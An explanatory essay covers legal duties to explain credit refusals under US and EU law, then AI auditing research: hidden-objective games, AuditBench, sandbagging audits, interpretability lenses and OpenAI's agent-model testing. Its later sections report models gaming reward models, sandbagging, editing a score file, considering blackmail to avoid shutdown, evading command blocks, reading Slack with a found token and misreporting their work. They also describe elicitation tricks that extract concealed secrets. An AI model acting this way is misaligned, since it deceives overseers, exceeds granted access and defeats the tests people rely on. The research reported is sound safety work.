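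Lenders don't have to justify their reasons for refusing credit. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal factor, the lender must disclose that, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. Regulation B would entitle Müller's refused credit card customer to the cause of the refusal, but not to the justification the customer also wanted.

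Congress expected the duty to discourage discrimination, because lenders would know they had to explain themselves. It also wanted applicants to be able to improve their finances or correct a lender's mistake.

### A circular that the agency withdrew

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) applied these rules to opaque models, concluding that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender could not defend itself by saying it didn't understand its own method. In a note, the agency added that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the accuracy of these approximations, which may be impossible for some models.

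The circular is no longer in force. According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the agency withdrew 67 guidance documents on 12 May 2025, including this circular and a 2023 circular on the use of sample refusal forms. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawals are not necessarily final.

However, the circular had only interpreted existing law. The act still requires any statement of reasons to give the specific reasons, and Regulation B still contains the wording the agency based its conclusion on. A lender that can't explain its refusals therefore still risks breaking the law, though the agency may be less likely to pursue it.

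The agency amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes. None removes the duty to give reasons, but one affects what applicants can do with them. Under the old "effects test", a neutral lending rule could count as discrimination if it disadvantaged a protected group more than others. Under the new text, quoted in the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a neutral criterion counts only if somebody designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or harm people. An opaque model can find such a proxy without anyone intending it, so an applicant who learns that their postcode counted against them may now find it harder to challenge the refusal under federal rules.

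From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Customers can't tell from a list of data which items led to the refusal, but they can use it to spot a debt that isn't theirs.

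### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an important decision about them by purely automated means. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of what this requires.

A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer, identified only as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that her credit was not good enough. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under the court's 2023 ruling, a credit score produced by another company counts as an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

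Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. Neither could explain why she had been refused. The company argued that it didn't have to tell her more because its method was a trade secret. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula and the value she had scored on each factor. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check what she was given.

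The Court of Justice held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, however complex they were, in a way that let CK understand which of her data it had used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. The judges reasoned that she had a right to contest the decision and couldn't do so properly without understanding the reasons for it. They suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

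If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. In Burrell's terms, giving CK the formula would have ended the secrecy, but she would still have lacked the training to read it.

An excellent record of accuracy would not have met the duty. Even if the assessments were right about 95 per cent of customers, CK might have been one of the other 5 per cent, and the overall figure would not have helped her to show it.

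### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act sets further requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's credit. Under Article 13, developers must make these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A bank might be able to interpret the output without understanding the model's internals. If the model gives an applicant a 26 per cent risk of default, the bank can check what share of earlier applicants with the same score defaulted.

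Under Article 86, a person seriously harmed by a decision based on such a system can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the right CK used, this one also applies when a bank employee makes the final decision with the help of a score. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which will now apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from Article 13, so the postponement may not formally cover it. But Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, so it will probably do little for refused borrowers before December 2027.

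### One refusal, several explanations

Suppose Ana applies for a car loan from an American lender that uses a traditional scorecard. The lender gives her points for each fact about her and refuses anyone with fewer than 100. Ana gets 80. The CFPB's comments on Regulation B approve two methods for choosing the principal reasons for a refusal, though the regulation doesn't require a particular method. The lender can find the factors on which Ana's points fell furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The table uses invented numbers.

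| | Ana's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 32 | 44 |
| Debt compared with income | 21 | 23 | 33 |
| Length of credit history | 14 | 24 | 25 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 22 | 23 |
| Total | 80 | 101 | 125 |

The reasons a lender gives for an applicant's low score depend on whom it compares her with. If it gives two reasons, it will cite the length of her credit history and her time in the job when it compares her with those who just passed, but her payment history and debt when it compares her with all applicants. Both answers are accurate. Anyone can read the scorecard, so opacity doesn't explain the difference.

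Suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with a neural network. It estimates Ana's risk of default at 26 per cent, and the lender refuses anyone above 22. The network doesn't award separate points for each fact, so the lender uses an attribution method, which estimates how much each fact contributed to the result. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) describes two popular ones, LIME and SHAP. LIME changes facts in copies of the application, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP adds the facts one at a time to a typical application and averages each fact's effect over every possible order.

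Suppose the network works as follows, though the lender doesn't know it. A typical applicant has a 4 per cent risk. A missed payment adds 16 percentage points, and so does high debt, but the two together still add only 16. A new job adds 6. Ana has all three, so her risk is 4 + 16 + 6 = 26 per cent.

In half of the orders, SHAP adds the missed payment before the debt, and the risk rises by 16. In the other half, the debt comes first, and the missed payment adds nothing. The missed payment gets the average, 8, and the debt gets 8 for the same reason. LIME can give a different result if the lender sets it to focus on copies with only one change. In those copies, removing either the missed payment or the debt doesn't change the risk, because the other is still there.

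| | SHAP | LIME, one change at a time | Ana's risk without this fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 8 | 0 | 26% (refused) |
| High debt | 8 | 0 | 26% (refused) |
| New job | 6 | 6 | 20% (accepted) |

If the lender uses SHAP and gives two reasons, it will tell Ana about her missed payment and her debt. If she pays off the debt and applies again, she will get the same score and another refusal. A lender that uses LIME will tell her only about the job. That points her to the one change that would get her the loan, but she won't learn that the missed payment and the debt account for most of her risk.

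Either list might satisfy Regulation B because it names factors the network used, or fail because it omits something Ana could reasonably call a principal reason. The two approved methods can't determine which, because they compare points on each factor and the network doesn't use points. The lender could list all three facts here, but a real model may use hundreds. For a customer in CK's position, the last column is closest to what the Court of Justice suggested.

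A real lender would also have to estimate the SHAP values, because three facts can be present or absent in eight combinations, but a hundred facts have about 10^30, far too many to try. The lender can check its estimates without looking inside the model, by changing the facts it named in a sample of refused applications and seeing whether the scores improve. Its notices only appear to comply if it prints the software's output without such a check, or if it picks whichever method gives each applicant the reasons least likely to cause a complaint.

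Demichelis quotes LIME's developers, who wrote that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. The Court of Justice has ruled that a complete description is not an adequate explanation. Lenders therefore have to simplify without leaving out anything that decided the case.

A readable model would make the estimates unnecessary but would still leave the lender some of the choice. An additive model like the one for pneumonia could show the overlap between the missed payment and the debt as a separate term, but the lender would still have to decide how to divide that term between the two.

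### Whether human lenders get an easier test

A loan officer's thinking is opaque too, so one could object that these rules hold AI to a double standard. Ross (2022) summarises the dispute in *AI and the expert*. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that many proposed rules demand more transparency from AI than is normal or necessary. Günther and Kasirzadeh replied that a stricter standard for AI is appropriate.

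American credit law holds human and automated decisions to the same standard, at least on paper. If a person makes the decision, the reasons must relate to the factors that person actually reviewed. EU law treats the two differently, because CK's right to an explanation covers only automated decisions. If an employee had read her file and refused her without using a score, she could not have demanded an explanation under the same article.

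In practice, human lenders may face an easier test even in America. An officer might write "insufficient income" when the applicant's accent made the difference, and might sincerely believe it. A lender can rerun a model with one fact changed, which nobody can do with an officer's decision. But a biased model affects everyone who applies, perhaps at several lenders that buy the same score, rather than only the customers one officer sees. This wider reach is a reason to test models more strictly than people, though not to exempt people from giving reasons.

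Ross thinks experts are a better comparison than ordinary people. Patients rely on doctors, and households on weather forecasters, without being able to follow their reasoning. Like Durán, she argues that other evidence of trustworthiness might replace transparency.

The comparison suits a mammogram reader better than a lender. A patient asks for a doctor's advice and can decline it, whereas a lender decides in its own interest and the applicant must accept the result. Ross herself says loan approval needs special attention because there are fair and unfair ways to decide it. She warns that a model could combine facts such as postcode and university in a way that amounts to judging people by race. Evidence that the model predicts defaults accurately would not rule this out.

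## An audit of a language model with a hidden objective

A language model can answer questions well while pursuing an aim that its developers never chose. In March 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a model to pursue an aim and conceal it, and then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model.

### A model that pleases its graders

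Developers often train a language model using scores from a second network, called a reward model. The language model can get high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Marks and colleagues invented a set of such mistakes and trained their model on documents that described them as fact. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and replies that recommend bottled water.

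The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it might add chocolate to a banana bread recipe. The model also began to exploit biases that were described in the documents but never rewarded in training. This suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, as well as some odd habits.

The four teams did not know the model's hidden objective or how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model text and read its replies, and did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders to look for suspicious features, searched the training data, and tried unusual prompts that drew out information missing from the model's usual replies.

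The successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth team had neither. No team had only one of the two, so we can't tell how much each contributed or credit the result to interpretability alone. The data was also unusually revealing because it included documents about the biases the model exploited. If a model developed a hidden aim by accident, its training data might not contain a description of that aim.

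At least one method, user persona sampling, needed neither advantage. The researchers had trained the model to keep its secret when writing as the assistant, and they suspected that this training would have less effect when the model wrote as someone else. An auditor can therefore have the model write the user's next message. This is a black-box method, although many chat services don't allow it.

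### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

People can't play such a game again once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, since it can start afresh each time. They gave it 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy.

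The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations that showed it or invented documents that described it. They then trained some models not to confess using only good replies to imitate, and others using confessions to avoid as well, which made them better at hiding the behaviour. Applying the four combinations of training to each of the 14 behaviours produced the 56 models.

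The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run, it listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 attempts per tool.

| What the agent had | How it works | Success rate |
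|---|---|---|
| Chat only | The agent writes messages and standing instructions. | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | A helper model writes many openings of ordinary text, and the target continues them. | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling with a helper | The helper sets up many conversations, and the target writes the user's next message. | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The helper chooses the first words of many replies, and the target finishes them. | 51.6% |
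| The same three methods without a helper | The agent has to think of the openings itself. | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | The agent reads transcripts from another automated auditor. | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The agent sees replies written while a change to the activations pushes the target towards honesty. | 22.3% |

The three best tools were black-box methods. Honesty steering, a white-box tool, did much worse than chat alone. It often made models report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these.

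The other four white-box tools were better than that. They were another form of steering, a set of sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which translates activations from the middle of the network into words), and an activation oracle (a separate model trained to describe activations in ordinary language).

The success of these tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. Among models trained on documents and good replies, with no examples of confessions to avoid, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made little difference when conversations replaced the documents. Among models also trained on examples of confessions to avoid, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Each of the four groups had 14 models, so these gains and losses almost cancel out. The four tools other than honesty steering averaged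 about 39 per cent, a little better than chat alone.

### When questions worked better

The agent found some hidden behaviours without any special tool. It reliably noticed when a model flattered everyone, because the flattery showed up in ordinary conversation. In 60 of 64 attempts, it also found the model that withheld information to protect animals.

Other behaviours appeared only in particular circumstances. Some models were sceptical about regulating AI, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 attempts when chatting with one version. Sparse autoencoders raised that to eight, because they turned up features about regulation and criticism of governments, which the agent then asked about. The activation oracle raised it to 14, and prefilling and text completion with a helper each reached 15.

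Some models gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, and reading the models' internals did not help at all in finding this behaviour. User persona sampling with a helper, in which the models write the user's side of the conversation, found it in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the models treated people from different companies.

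Useful evidence from the internals did not always lead to the right answer. One behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues observed the same problem with some black-box evidence. A more capable agent, or a person with time to think, might have made better use of both kinds of evidence.

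Text completion revealed the planted behaviour in over 80 per cent of attempts on models trained on documents, probably in part because of how the researchers had planted it. A model trained on documents about its own faults may well produce similar text when asked to continue a document. No tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest models, which had been trained on conversations and shown examples of confessions to avoid.

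*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) reports similar results with smaller secrets. One kind of model gave advice suited to a woman, or to a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. Another followed a coded instruction but refused to reveal it. A third hinted at a secret word, such as "gold", without ever writing it.

The auditor was a small language model that had to guess the secret. For the first two kinds of secret, it guessed correctly more than 90 per cent of the time when shown the results of prefilling or user persona sampling. With prefilling, a model that refuses to answer "What is your secret?" may still complete a reply that begins "My secret is". None of the methods worked well on the secret word at first, though asking for it in another language helped.

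White-box methods also helped the auditor, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret to produce the reply, so its activations may contain no trace of the secret. In an earlier draft, they had trained two kinds of model without mixing in unrelated conversations. This left such strong traces of the secret word in the activations that white-box methods were unrealistically effective at finding it.

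### Knowing that there is something to find

The auditors in these experiments had an advantage that real auditors lack. Marks's teams did not know the aim, but because they were taking part in an exercise, they could suspect that somebody had planted one. The agent in *AuditBench* was told to find a planted behaviour. An auditor who knows that something is wrong will keep looking until they find it, but one examining a new commercial model has to decide when to stop.

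The auditors also had little reason to worry about false alarms. The *AuditBench* agent succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right, with no penalty for wrong ones. False alarms matter more when hidden aims are rare. Suppose ten models in a thousand have one, and an audit detects eight of them but also flags one clean model in ten. It will flag 107 models, and only 8 of them, about 7 per cent, will have a hidden aim.

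*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors tried to tell sandbagging models from harmless ones. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test to conceal an ability. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, and gave harmless models odd habits to confuse the auditors. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly. In a second round, when they could train the models, they got two right.

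Black-box methods failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model well. Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, were more promising, but some of the odd habits, such as double negatives, also triggered them. Training a model on a single correct answer from the test was the most effective technique. It restored the full ability of every sandbagging model, and nobody had to understand how the models had been hiding that ability. But some harmless models also improved, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging.

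This game limits what we can conclude from *AuditBench*. Questioning a model worked better than reading its internals in *AuditBench*, but it failed in this game against people who had prepared for it. The game may also have been harder than many real audits, because the first team had trained its models to fool the second.

### Whether safety depends on understanding

A month after Marks and colleagues published their audit, Amodei described it in *The Urgency of Interpretability* as useful practice. He reported that several teams had succeeded and that interpretability tools had helped some of them. He argued more broadly that many of AI's risks follow from its opacity. Developers who don't know how a model works can't rule out that it will do something harmful. They also can't list all the prompts that would get around its safeguards, so they have to find them by trial and error.

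Amodei added that opacity keeps AI from being used at all in some settings. Banks and operators of safety-critical systems avoid it because a few mistakes could be very harmful and nobody can set firm limits on those mistakes. He wrote that the law is also an obstacle in mortgage lending because it requires explanations, as American rules on credit refusals do.

Amodei's argument is strongest on deception. He said that looking for deceit by talking to a model is like asking people whether they are terrorists. If a model behaves well because it is being tested, more tests of the same kind will repeat the misleading result. Reading its internals might provide evidence that doesn't depend on its good behaviour.

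Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an AI safety researcher, had already disputed the value of this approach in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He reviewed the ways people expected interpretability to make AI safer and argued that other methods would work better for most of them. He thought that detecting deception by reading a network was infeasible and that preventing it was more workable, for instance by building systems that reason in text people can read. *AuditBench* supports his view that interpretability often has easier alternatives, but it doesn't show that those alternatives are good enough, since the best tool still failed in 42 per cent of attempts.

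Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, took a position between the two in May 2025. He had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to make powerful AI systems highly reliable. He now thought that people who argued this saw the faults of black-box testing but overlooked equally serious faults in interpretability. Interpretability tools describe a network only approximately, so a researcher who finds no sign of deception can't rule it out. Nanda doubted that either approach would be highly reliable against a system much more intelligent than people.

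He recommended using both, and suggested ways to make black-box tests harder to fool, such as reading a model's written reasoning or asking many copies the same question and looking for inconsistencies. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Nanda said he hoped researchers could learn to detect 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time, which would be useful if other techniques filled the gaps.

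Combining methods helps only if they miss different things. Suppose that questioning a model misses 40 per cent of hidden aims and reading its internals misses 60 per cent. If the misses are independent, the two methods together miss only 24 per cent. If reading the internals also misses every aim that questioning misses, they still miss 40 per cent. As with Butler and Finelli's voting programs, nobody can assume that the misses are independent. Nearly every tool failed on the hardest models in *AuditBench*.

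Some commenters on Nanda's argument thought that experiments with planted secrets make black-box methods look better than they are. AI companies put far more effort into training a commercial model to sound friendly and honest than researchers put into these test models. A commercial model's words may therefore reveal less about its aims than a test model's do, which would make its internals relatively more valuable. If so, *AuditBench* understates what interpretability can contribute.

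### A more modest programme

In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Its post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, proposes judging research by its results on a measurable task connected to safety. It also recommends that researchers start with the simplest method, such as writing a better prompt or reading the model's reasoning, and develop a more complicated one only if that fails.

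The team had learned this partly from its own work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them, often trying to make them reconstruct a network's activations more accurately. Accuracy improved, but the researchers couldn't tell how much that mattered. They learned more by trying to use the autoencoders on tasks. For instance, they had expected a classifier built from readable features to handle unfamiliar data better, but it mostly did not.

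In one of the team's examples, an interpretability method revealed misbehaviour that black-box tests had missed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers at Anthropic used steering to weaken this recognition, the model misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. The research organisation FAR.AI notes in its summary of the episode in Nanda (2025), *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that simple steering worked better than more complex methods. To use steering, the researchers had to find something inside the model but didn't have to understand all of it.

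A critic of the new programme objected that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton could hardly have predicted how mechanics would be used before he had worked it out. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The team doesn't rule out that complete reverse-engineering could work with more time, and doesn't ask everyone else to stop trying.

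### What Anthropic could read by 2026

Amodei had said that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was also willing to bet strongly that within five to ten years, by 2035 at the latest, interpretability would work like an MRI scan and diagnose problems even in very advanced models.

The most ambitious published attempt so far is by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from Anthropic. They looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Their method, the Jacobian lens, calculates how a small change in the activations h at one layer would change the activations at the last layer, and averages this over a thousand texts:

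J = average of ∂h(last layer) / ∂h

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W turns the model's final activations into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The norm function rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The older logit lens leaves out J, so it treats activations in the middle of the network as if they were encoded the same way as those at the end. The averaging matters because a change might lead to a particular word in one text by coincidence, and Gurnee and colleagues wanted changes that tend to produce that word in general.

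The words the lens shows seem to play a part in the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes asking Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens shows "spider" before the model answers 8. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. They compare these patterns to the brain's global workspace, which, according to a theory in neuroscience, makes some information available for speech and reasoning. The patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and without them it still speaks fluently but largely fails at multi-step reasoning.

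Anthropic also applied the lens to transcripts from its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one transcript, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model wrote the false numbers. This was evidence about the model's intention, but a reader could already see the edit in the transcript.

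The lens was more informative about Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged situation where blackmail might prevent the model's shutdown. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 trials, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these and similar words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials. It still did not in the other 167, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising that the situation was staged.

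They also returned to the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to please reward models. They gave it ordinary prompts, such as a simple multiplication, and looked at the 25 highest-scoring words at the start of its reply. "Reward" and "bias" appeared consistently, even when the prompt was unrelated to them. Neither word appeared in a similar model without the hidden objective. The logit lens didn't find either word in the model with the hidden objective.

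This comes closer than the original game to showing what a model's internals can reveal without the training data. But the researchers already knew the aim and counted the two words that matched it, "reward" and "bias". Most of the other words in their examples were ones like "chat", "assistant" and "prompt", which a model might produce when starting a reply. A team that didn't know the aim would have had to notice the two relevant words among these and guess what they meant.

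In another test, they examined a model at several stages of training that taught it to cheat at programming. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared after the model had trained on documents about cheating, before the stage that rewarded it for cheating. The words became more common after that stage, but an auditor could not tell from their presence alone which stage a model had reached.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the models, but the company invited outside comments. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nanda independently reproduced some of the findings on an open model.

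Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens is enough to monitor a model's aims. The lens can show only concepts that have a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and people can't make sense of some of its results. A model might also cheat automatically, without using the patterns the lens detects, just as it can continue a Spanish text without using the pattern for "Spanish".

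Judging by these results, Anthropic had not reached Amodei's first target by July 2026, though the deadline had not passed. To show that interpretability reliably detects most problems, researchers would need to test it on models whose faults they don't already know, and measure how many problems it misses and how often it raises false alarms. Users of the lens have found telling words in models they already suspected. A blind test that included harmless models, like the one at the UK AI Security Institute, would better measure how close the company is to the target.

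## One OpenAI model released and its successor withheld

AI companies have to decide whether to release a model before anyone can reliably tell its aims from its weights. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and on 28 September it confirmed that it had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a closely related model. Nobody fully understood how either model's internals produced its behaviour, and OpenAI distinguished between the two by how they behaved in tests.

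### What OpenAI knew about Astra

Both models can work as agents that write code, browse the web and use office software for a person. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Several of the report's tests measure how often an agent oversteps its limits.

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
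|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked commands | A second model has blocked a command as unsafe, and the agent retries it or gets round the block. | 5% | 0% |
| Warnings | The agent meets an access error or a policy restriction and looks for a way round it. | 64% | 19% |
| Very hard hacking problems | The agent attacks a planted target outside its task. | 55.4% | 0% |
| Office work | The agent causes harm nobody intended, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak. | 18.8% | 3.4% |
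| Office work, with rules on when to ask the user | As above | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Replayed coding tasks | A monitor flags a serious overstep. | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The first three rows give results at the models' highest reasoning setting. OpenAI built the tests in the first two rows after Astra had finished training, so Astra could not have trained on them. For the third, OpenAI chose the hardest problems in an academic hacking benchmark and planted an easier target that the agent was not allowed to attack. Astra left that target alone and solved the real problem 1.3 per cent of the time. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the older model's failure rate as 48 per cent rather than 55.4, without specifying the reasoning setting.

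For the last row, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own employees had given to coding agents. It restored each conversation up to the final step and had both models continue from there with simulated tools. A monitor flagged actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Astra was flagged 34 times and the older model 73 times. In one case, an employee had asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. A team that gave Astra 100 similar tasks a day could expect one such flag about every 16 days.

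Astra did worse in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which gave it difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. It attacked simulated targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. OpenAI's own hacking test had recorded no such attacks. On 9 September the company added a warning to its report that finding no failures in these tests doesn't establish that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere.

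OpenAI therefore knew that Astra sometimes overstepped, and released it with restrictions. Axios's *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first, with paying customers to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers kept access to its strongest hacking abilities, because Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes further protections against misuse, including trained refusals and separate programs that look for attempted attacks. OpenAI also monitors all outside use in which Astra operates tools. Most of the tests in the table ran without these protections, so they measured the model alone rather than the protected system that customers use.

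### Why OpenAI withheld the next version

GPT-6.1 Astra wrote better, handled complex jobs by itself and was less "lazy", according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*, which relays an interview that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave to The Wall Street Journal. But the model sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also occasionally carried on without checking with the user, and even used outside tools and services when that could be risky.

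Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian summary of Reuters' reporting, adds that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than the previous version. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on telling users what work it had done.

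All these reasons concern the model's behaviour. OpenAI was still investigating the cause of the faults when it announced the decision. It hoped to reuse the base model, which is the network after the first long stage of training on text, before developers train it to act as an assistant. That plan suggests OpenAI expected different later training to avoid the faults, but it doesn't explain why they occurred.

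An explanation of why the agent misreported its work would have helped with the repair, and might have saved the October release. Without a repair, an explanation seems unlikely to have changed the decision, because the agent would still have misreported its work.

Jain said that safety involves a trade-off, because OpenAI wants a model that respects its boundaries but keeps working when a task gets hard. An agent that gives up at the first access error is of little use, but one trained to persist may also keep going when it should stop and ask. Engineers can measure both tendencies without knowing how the model's weights produce them.

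### What outsiders cannot check

Anyone with access to the released version of Astra can try it on their own work, as Prisma did with Bun, but the public can't try GPT-6.1 Astra. The published accounts of Jain's explanation describe two faults but give neither the failure rates nor the rate OpenAI would have accepted. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much worse the model was than its predecessor, and they have to take OpenAI's word that safety was the reason for dropping it.

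OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tests whether models conceal or misrepresent obstacles that stop them from completing a task. According to the company's summary of the results, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this general kind but was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work.

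That fault resembles one of the two for which OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra. Astra may have been far worse, but outsiders cannot tell without its figures. They can tell from the two decisions that OpenAI is willing to withhold a model because of its behaviour, but not how bad that behaviour must be.

Much of the evidence in favour of Astra also comes from OpenAI. The employees' tasks are private, so nobody else can rerun them. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined a nearly final version, but for only three days, and it could read the model's reasoning on two of them. It could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra's with that of an older model, GPT-5.5.

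### When a model recognises a test

OpenAI could reject GPT-6.1 Astra because it had failed tests, but to release GPT-6 Astra, it had to assume that a model that passed tests would behave the same way in use. *GPT-6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a review on the forum LessWrong, disputes this assumption. It argues that OpenAI was not justified in treating some of GPT-6 Astra's better behaviour as good news, because the improvement could be a warning sign.

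The main reason for doubt is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in 2 per cent of the tasks it takes to be real, and never in those it takes to be tests. Testers will measure a rate of 1 per cent if it recognises half of the tests, and zero if it recognises all of them. Engineers need large numbers of trials to rule out rare failures, but here more trials will only make them more confident in the wrong figure.

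Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that this rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run. Later rates are higher in some settings, but the tests differ too much to show a single trend.

| Measured by | Setting | Model | Share showing awareness |
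|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo and OpenAI, 2025 | One experimental training run | At the start | 2% |
| | | At the end | 20.6% |
| Apollo, 2026 | Staged tests of deception and sabotage | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| | | GPT-6 Astra, same reasoning setting | 41.1% |
| | | GPT-6 Astra, highest setting | 50.6% |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Replayed coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| | | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |

In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained what harm false data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. That would normally support a failure rate below about one in 6,700 for the same task, if the runs were independent. But Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's aims in either direction, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had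 so little time to test it.

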